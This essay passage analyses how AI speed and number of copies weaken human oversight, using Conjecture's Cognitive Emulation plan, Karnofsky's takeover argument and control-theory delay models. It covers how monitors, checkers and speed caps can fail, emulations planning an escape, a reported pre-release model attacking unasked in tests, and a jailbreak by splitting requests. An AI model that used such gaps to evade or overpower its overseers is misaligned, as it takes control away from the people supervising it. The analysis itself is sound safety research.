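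It also gives a test. One should be able to replace the people in any system with cognitive emulations without drastically changing how the system behaves.

A fast emulation would fail this test. If a bank replaced its loan officers with emulations that worked fifty times faster, the bank would soon behave very differently. Yet Conjecture set no limit on speed or copies, and both plans for the systems needed many copies or faster-than-human speed. The company hoped they would vastly accelerate research on controlling smarter AI. Connor Leahy, who co-founded and led Conjecture, said in a 2023 interview that he would also use them to produce enormous economic value and trade it for promises not to build AGI.

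A critic in the comments on Conjecture's post saw the same problem. One human-level system running at human speed achieves what an employer could get by hiring someone. A thousand of them running at a thousand times human speed would do a million years of thinking per year, which makes them a completely different system. But many systems fall between these two. One emulation at k = 50 that only proves theorems would be far more useful than one employee, and it's hard to see how it would threaten anyone.

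### What became of the programme

A few months later, Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) described a more restricted system. The design excluded autonomous agents and swarms, kept a person in the loop, and was meant to produce reasoning that users could read and correct. If this worked, the main danger would shift from the AI having the wrong goals to people using it for harmful ends.

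Conjecture also sought partners for *Tactics*, a programming product it called the foundation of cognitive emulation. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) laid out five phases of work, with cognitive emulation as the last.

In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing. He moved to ControlAI, a non-profit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligence. The roadmap was only fifteen months old, so Conjecture probably never reached the last phase. The central promise, a powerful system whose abilities reliably stay within a known range, therefore remains untested. The closure is weak evidence against the idea, because small companies close for many reasons.

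### The argument from pace

Suppose builders could keep that promise. There is still an objection:

1. Laws and institutions restrain people partly because people work at a human pace.
2. In thought-bound fields, a fast AI of human ability works at many times that pace.
3. Therefore, keeping an AI's reasoning within the human range doesn't keep its effects within the range that laws and institutions can handle.

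In a comment on *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* (March 2023), a reader asked whether a system that writes long texts in seconds, around the clock, is still within the range of human abilities. At k = 50, such a system does 210 forty-hour weeks of thinking in one calendar week.

Charlotte, one of the three readers, thinks that people and advanced AI can both in principle compute anything computable, so predicting a system's capabilities means asking whether it can do something in finite time and with few enough errors. If she is right, speed is part of ability, and limiting only the quality of a system's reasoning doesn't fully limit its ability.

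### Which rules depend on a human pace

Many safeguards against human misconduct depend on people working at human speed. An auditor who visits once a year gives a dishonest bookkeeper one year to hide the evidence. An AI bookkeeper that thinks 50 times faster (k = 50) would have the equivalent of fifty years. Criminal law mostly works by catching and punishing people afterwards, which helps less if the harm is complete before anyone notices it.

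Sandberg describes societies as having layers that change at different speeds, from fashions and social norms down to laws and constitutions. This lets people observe and control what happens in the faster layers. If the speeds become too different, control becomes meaningless. He suggests that such a gap contributed to the financial crisis, because regulators didn't understand the new financial instruments.

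Other rules work no matter how fast the AI is. If a bank limits transfers from an account to £10,000 a day, a thief can't transfer more than that by working faster. If a contract needs two human signatures, the AI has to wait for them. Institutions could therefore adapt by relying less on inspections and more on caps and prior approval, but honest users would have to wait too.

One commenter on Conjecture's post doubted that institutions restrain people well even now, citing the companies racing to build AI. Another replied that food companies no longer routinely and knowingly poison their food, as they did in Victorian times. Both points are fair, but the improvement in food took generations.

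### What an AI can do overnight

How far an AI gets ahead of its supervisors depends on the waiting share. Suppose a supervisor goes home at five and returns at nine the next morning. The table shows how many hours of a person's work an AI with k = 50 could finish in those sixteen hours, using illustrative waiting shares.

| Work | Waiting share w | Human hours completed overnight |
|---|---|---|
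| Searching for a proof or a software flaw | 0 | 800 |
| Programming with quick automatic tests | 0.05 | 232 |
| An office project | 0.5 | 31 |
| A clinical trial | 0.95 | 17 |

When an AI does eight hundred hours of work overnight, its supervisor returns to twenty working weeks of output. But a clinical trial would be barely further along than if a person had worked through the night. So the argument from pace is right about a few fields and mostly wrong about the rest of the economy.

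### What speed cannot supply

Limiting the quality of an AI's thinking still prevents some things, even if the AI is fast. A human-bounded AI will never invent a weapon that depends on an idea no human mind could reach in any amount of time. Fifty times as much thinking time is fewer than six doublings, which is not enough to close a very large gap even between chess engines.

But nobody knows where the upper limit of human ability lies. A commenter on Conjecture's post points out that people did arithmetic badly until they had a positional number system and surprisingly well afterwards, though their brains hadn't changed. A fast AI could invent many such tools for itself, and its builders' original measurements would then understate what it can do.

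*Questions about Conjecure’s CoEm proposal* raises a related problem. Someone who fully understood a two-year-old's brain could tell what the child can do now, but not necessarily what the same brain will be able to do at thirty. At k = 50, those 28 years pass in less than seven months.

Sandberg uses the term "change budget" for how much a person, program or organisation can change before it loses its identity. Faster information processing uses up this budget sooner. After two and a half years at k = 50, an emulation that never stopped would have more experience than the oldest person who ever lived, and knowledge of human minds would be a poor guide to its behaviour. Its owner could restart it from a saved copy every week, but it would lose everything it had learned since that copy was saved.

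The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion. Limiting an AI's thinking to human quality rules out some achievements altogether, but it hardly limits how much human-level work the AI can do or how soon. Human-level work is enough to break into a power company, for example.

### Several hundred million ordinary minds

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI wouldn't have to be smarter than people to overpower them. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. If that many copies with human skills wanted to take control, they would threaten civilisation.

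They would have no bodies, but Karnofsky thinks they could get money, recruit human allies and operate machines remotely.

His estimate relied on forecasts of how much computing the training would take, and it could be badly off. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, far fewer than several hundred million. But the argument would still be worrying if the true number were a hundredth of his estimate.

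Many copies working together may also achieve less than their number suggests. Under the earlier formula for effective labour, with λ = 0.4, a hundred million copies achieve only about 1,600 times as much as one. That exponent suits a shared research project, where people duplicate each other's work, but it greatly underestimates what the copies could do in a hundred million separate frauds or break-ins, which need hardly any coordination.

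A bigger gap in Karnofsky's essay is motive. The essay is mainly about whether AIs could defeat humanity, but they would also have to want to. Human-like minds might disagree with each other, and some might side with people. He accepts that a balance of power could protect people from many other dangers, but not from AIs that coordinate against humanity.

One commenter on Conjecture's post imagined a civilisation of fast emulations with thousands of years to plan an escape. The commenter thought the emulations probably wouldn't want to wipe people out if they kept something like human values. Conjecture's proposal doesn't provide that reassurance, because Conjecture expected builders to be able to leave out most human emotions, values and desires.

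The millions of conspirators in Karnofsky's argument have to send each other messages, and somebody may intercept one. A single mind at k = 50 can plan for a subjective year in about a week without sending any, though it is much easier to switch off than millions would be. Conjecture's later rule against swarms deals with the millions, but it would not restrain a single fast mind unless the person in the loop slowed that mind down.

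### When the controller falls behind

Sandberg calls the difference in speed between a computation and its controller a "cybernetic gap", and the difference in speed between the computation and the human world an "ethical gap". The ethical gap makes it hard for people to decide what goals the computation should have. Control can fail because the controller can't follow events or decide quickly enough. It can also fail when every part works properly but the whole misbehaves, or when the parts can't coordinate in time.

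A slow controller can make things worse, as when someone steering a boat reacts late, turns too far and then has to turn back. A standard equation describes the simplest case:

dx/dt = −g · x(t − τ)

Here x is how far the boat is off course, τ is the delay before the controller reacts, and g is how strongly it corrects. The boat settles on its course only if g · τ is less than π/2 (about 1.57). Above that, each swing is wider than the last.

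Suppose a supervisor takes an hour to react to a system, and the system then becomes fifty times faster. In that hour, the system now does what used to be fifty hours of work. To keep things stable, the supervisor has to make corrections fifty times gentler, so an error takes much longer to remove. Sandberg points out that nothing changes if the supervisor also becomes fifty times faster.

Even a supervisor who only needs to stop an AI, not steer it, must notice the problem in time. Sandberg compares the flight times of nuclear missiles: about 30 minutes between Moscow and Washington, just long enough for a phone call, and five minutes between Islamabad and Delhi. Without time to deliberate, people can only carry out a plan they made in advance.

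Speed also creates pressure to take people out of the loop. Sandberg notes that as drones get faster, the pilot becomes the bottleneck, and others blame the pilot both for the delay and for any morally questionable decision. The slowest participant sets the pace of any interaction, so fast systems do better by interacting mostly with each other. Similarly, at the software company that doubled its pull requests, people reviewed a smaller share of the changes as AI wrote more of them.

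### Where usefulness and danger overlap

The fields where speed helps most include some of the most dangerous, and cybersecurity is the clearest example. A fast AI could protect thousands of companies by finding security flaws before attackers do. But an attack also starts with finding flaws, and a fast AI could carry out the rest of it overnight.

Physical plans take longer than digital ones. Someone who designs a new weapon with a fast AI still has to buy materials, build the weapon and test it. Each step takes days or months, leaves traces and gives the authorities a chance to intervene if they are looking.

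AI research is dangerous for a different reason, which is that a fast AI of human ability could work on removing the limit on its own ability. Leahy said in the same interview that he expected it to be straightforward to make a cognitive emulation superhuman by changing a few variables, and that the result would be fatal. Long training runs frustrate researchers but help with safety, because a run that takes three months gives people three months to stop it. They would not have that warning if the change needed no new training.

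Mathematics gains as much from speed as any other work does, but it is less dangerous than cyber work because mathematical results outside cryptography are hard to use to harm people.

### Pausing a fast mind

Digital work also has safety advantages over physical work. Unlike an employer with human staff, the owner of an AI can record every command it gives and every word it writes, stop it mid-sentence, and restart it from a copy saved the day before.

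One person can't read the records as fast as the AI produces them. Keeping up with one copy of a leading model would take nine or ten people at standard speed and about 140 at 750 tokens per second. But another model can keep up easily, since language models read much faster than they write. In Sandberg's terms, using a model as the reader speeds up the controller along with the system.

The checker doesn't need to understand everything, either, because it can pause the AI and call a person whenever something looks suspicious. Suppose a 100-hour job takes the AI two hours at k = 50, and the checker pauses it ten times for half an hour each. The job then takes seven hours, which is about fourteen times faster than a person.

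A checker built from the same model as the AI it checks may overlook the same things, or even help to hide them. A simpler program with fixed rules avoids that problem but catches only what its designers thought of, like a circuit breaker on a stock exchange. Somebody also has to act on the records. After the attack on Hugging Face ended, a week passed before OpenAI identified its own agents as the probable source.

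Finally, pausing an AI can't undo what it has already done. Sandberg warns that acting quickly can remove later choices, for example by releasing information. Once an AI has published a secret or copied itself to somebody else's computer, stopping the original won't retract the secret or delete the copy. Checks are therefore most valuable just before an irreversible action.

### What a speed cap takes away

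The simplest remedy is to limit k. The table shows how much faster than a person an AI would finish a task, according to the speedup formula, with k left at 50, capped at 10, and capped at 2.

| Waiting share w | k = 50 | k = 10 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 14.5 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.03 |

Capping an AI's thinking at 10 times human speed removes four fifths of the speedup in work limited only by thinking, but only about 7% of it when half the task is waiting. The cap would barely slow a clinical trial but would greatly slow mathematics, and it would prevent very little harm in either. It therefore makes more sense to cap speed only in dangerous fields than everywhere.

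It may be better still to let the AI think fast and delay the release of its work. If a job needs 100 hours of thinking at human speed, an AI capped at k = 10 takes ten hours, and supervisors have to follow the work as it happens. At k = 50, the AI finishes in two hours, and an eight-hour hold gives supervisors time to examine the finished work within the same ten hours. A hold doesn't help, though, if the AI can do damage while it works, as it can inside a live network.

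A cap is also hard to define. Token rate is a poor measure of thinking speed, so a company could obey a limit on tokens per second and still get a faster AI by using a model that needs fewer tokens. Sandberg thinks governments can impose speed limits in particular areas, for example by requiring delays on stock exchanges, but are unlikely to control the growth of technology in general.

### Counting copies

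Limiting the number of copies addresses Karnofsky's worry more directly. The limit has to depend on speed, because 100 copies running day and night at k = 50 do as much thinking as 21,000 full-time employees.

One commenter on Conjecture's post suggested a simple legal rule that an AI may not do anything one couldn't pay an employee to do. This would work well for limiting the quality of an AI's work, but to limit speed and numbers, lawmakers would also have to specify how many employees the comparison allows and how much time they get.

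Limiting how many copies of an AI can run at once greatly slows jobs that split into many parts, such as checking every program a hospital uses, but it doesn't slow a single copy working on one proof. The limit works only while the developer controls the model, because nobody can count the copies of an open-weight model that people run on their own machines.

### Reasoning that people can read

If an AI's reasoning stays readable, a person can inspect a sample of it. Suppose a harmful plan appears at 20 random places in the text, and a reader would recognise it at any of them. If the AI writes 50 tokens per second, one person has time to read about a tenth of the text and has an 88% chance of seeing the plan at least once. At 750 tokens per second, the same person can read about 0.7%, and the chance falls to 13%. Readable reasoning therefore protects people much better when the AI runs at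 moderate speed, or when fast programs choose which parts a person reads.

Imitating people may not make the reasoning readable. A chess player who commented on Conjecture's post said that most of his skill comes from an intuition he can't explain, and that AlphaZero, a chess program based on a neural network, seemed to play the way he does. A faithful imitation of his thinking would include the part he can't put into words. If builders replaced that part with explicit steps, the system would probably play worse. Conjecture itself compares AlphaZero with Deep Blue, the older program that beat the world champion in 1997. Deep Blue took far more custom work by people and was much weaker.

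### Closing one field: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has tried restricting a model's use in a single field. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber security on the company's risk scale. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. The public version, which OpenAI began to release two days later, refuses advanced cyber requests but still helps with mathematics, ordinary programming and office work. OpenAI plans to widen access gradually through a programme called Daybreak.

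The same method would work for an AI limited to human ability, though Astra isn't one. It keeps most of the benefit of speed, whereas a general cap on speed would slow down mathematical work as well as hacking.

The boundary is difficult to draw, because looking for a flaw in your own program is nearly the same task as looking for one in somebody else's. The Chinese group that used Claude for espionage got past its training by splitting the attack into harmless-looking pieces. Refusing requests also does little to prevent attacks that an AI starts without being asked. In September The Next Web reported, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, that a pre-release Astra attacked unasked in 29.2% of AISI's simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people install.) OpenAI's cyber filters were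 off in those tests, so the figure doesn't show how often the public version would do it.

The restriction also takes a tool away from defenders outside the small group. In the earlier example, the exposure window was shortest when only defenders had the fast AI, which is what OpenAI can hope for by choosing its testers carefully. But if attackers have an equally good model from somewhere else and most defenders don't, the restriction makes the window longer than it would be if everyone had the AI. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, so OpenAI may have only that long to get Astra's full abilities to the people who need them for defence.
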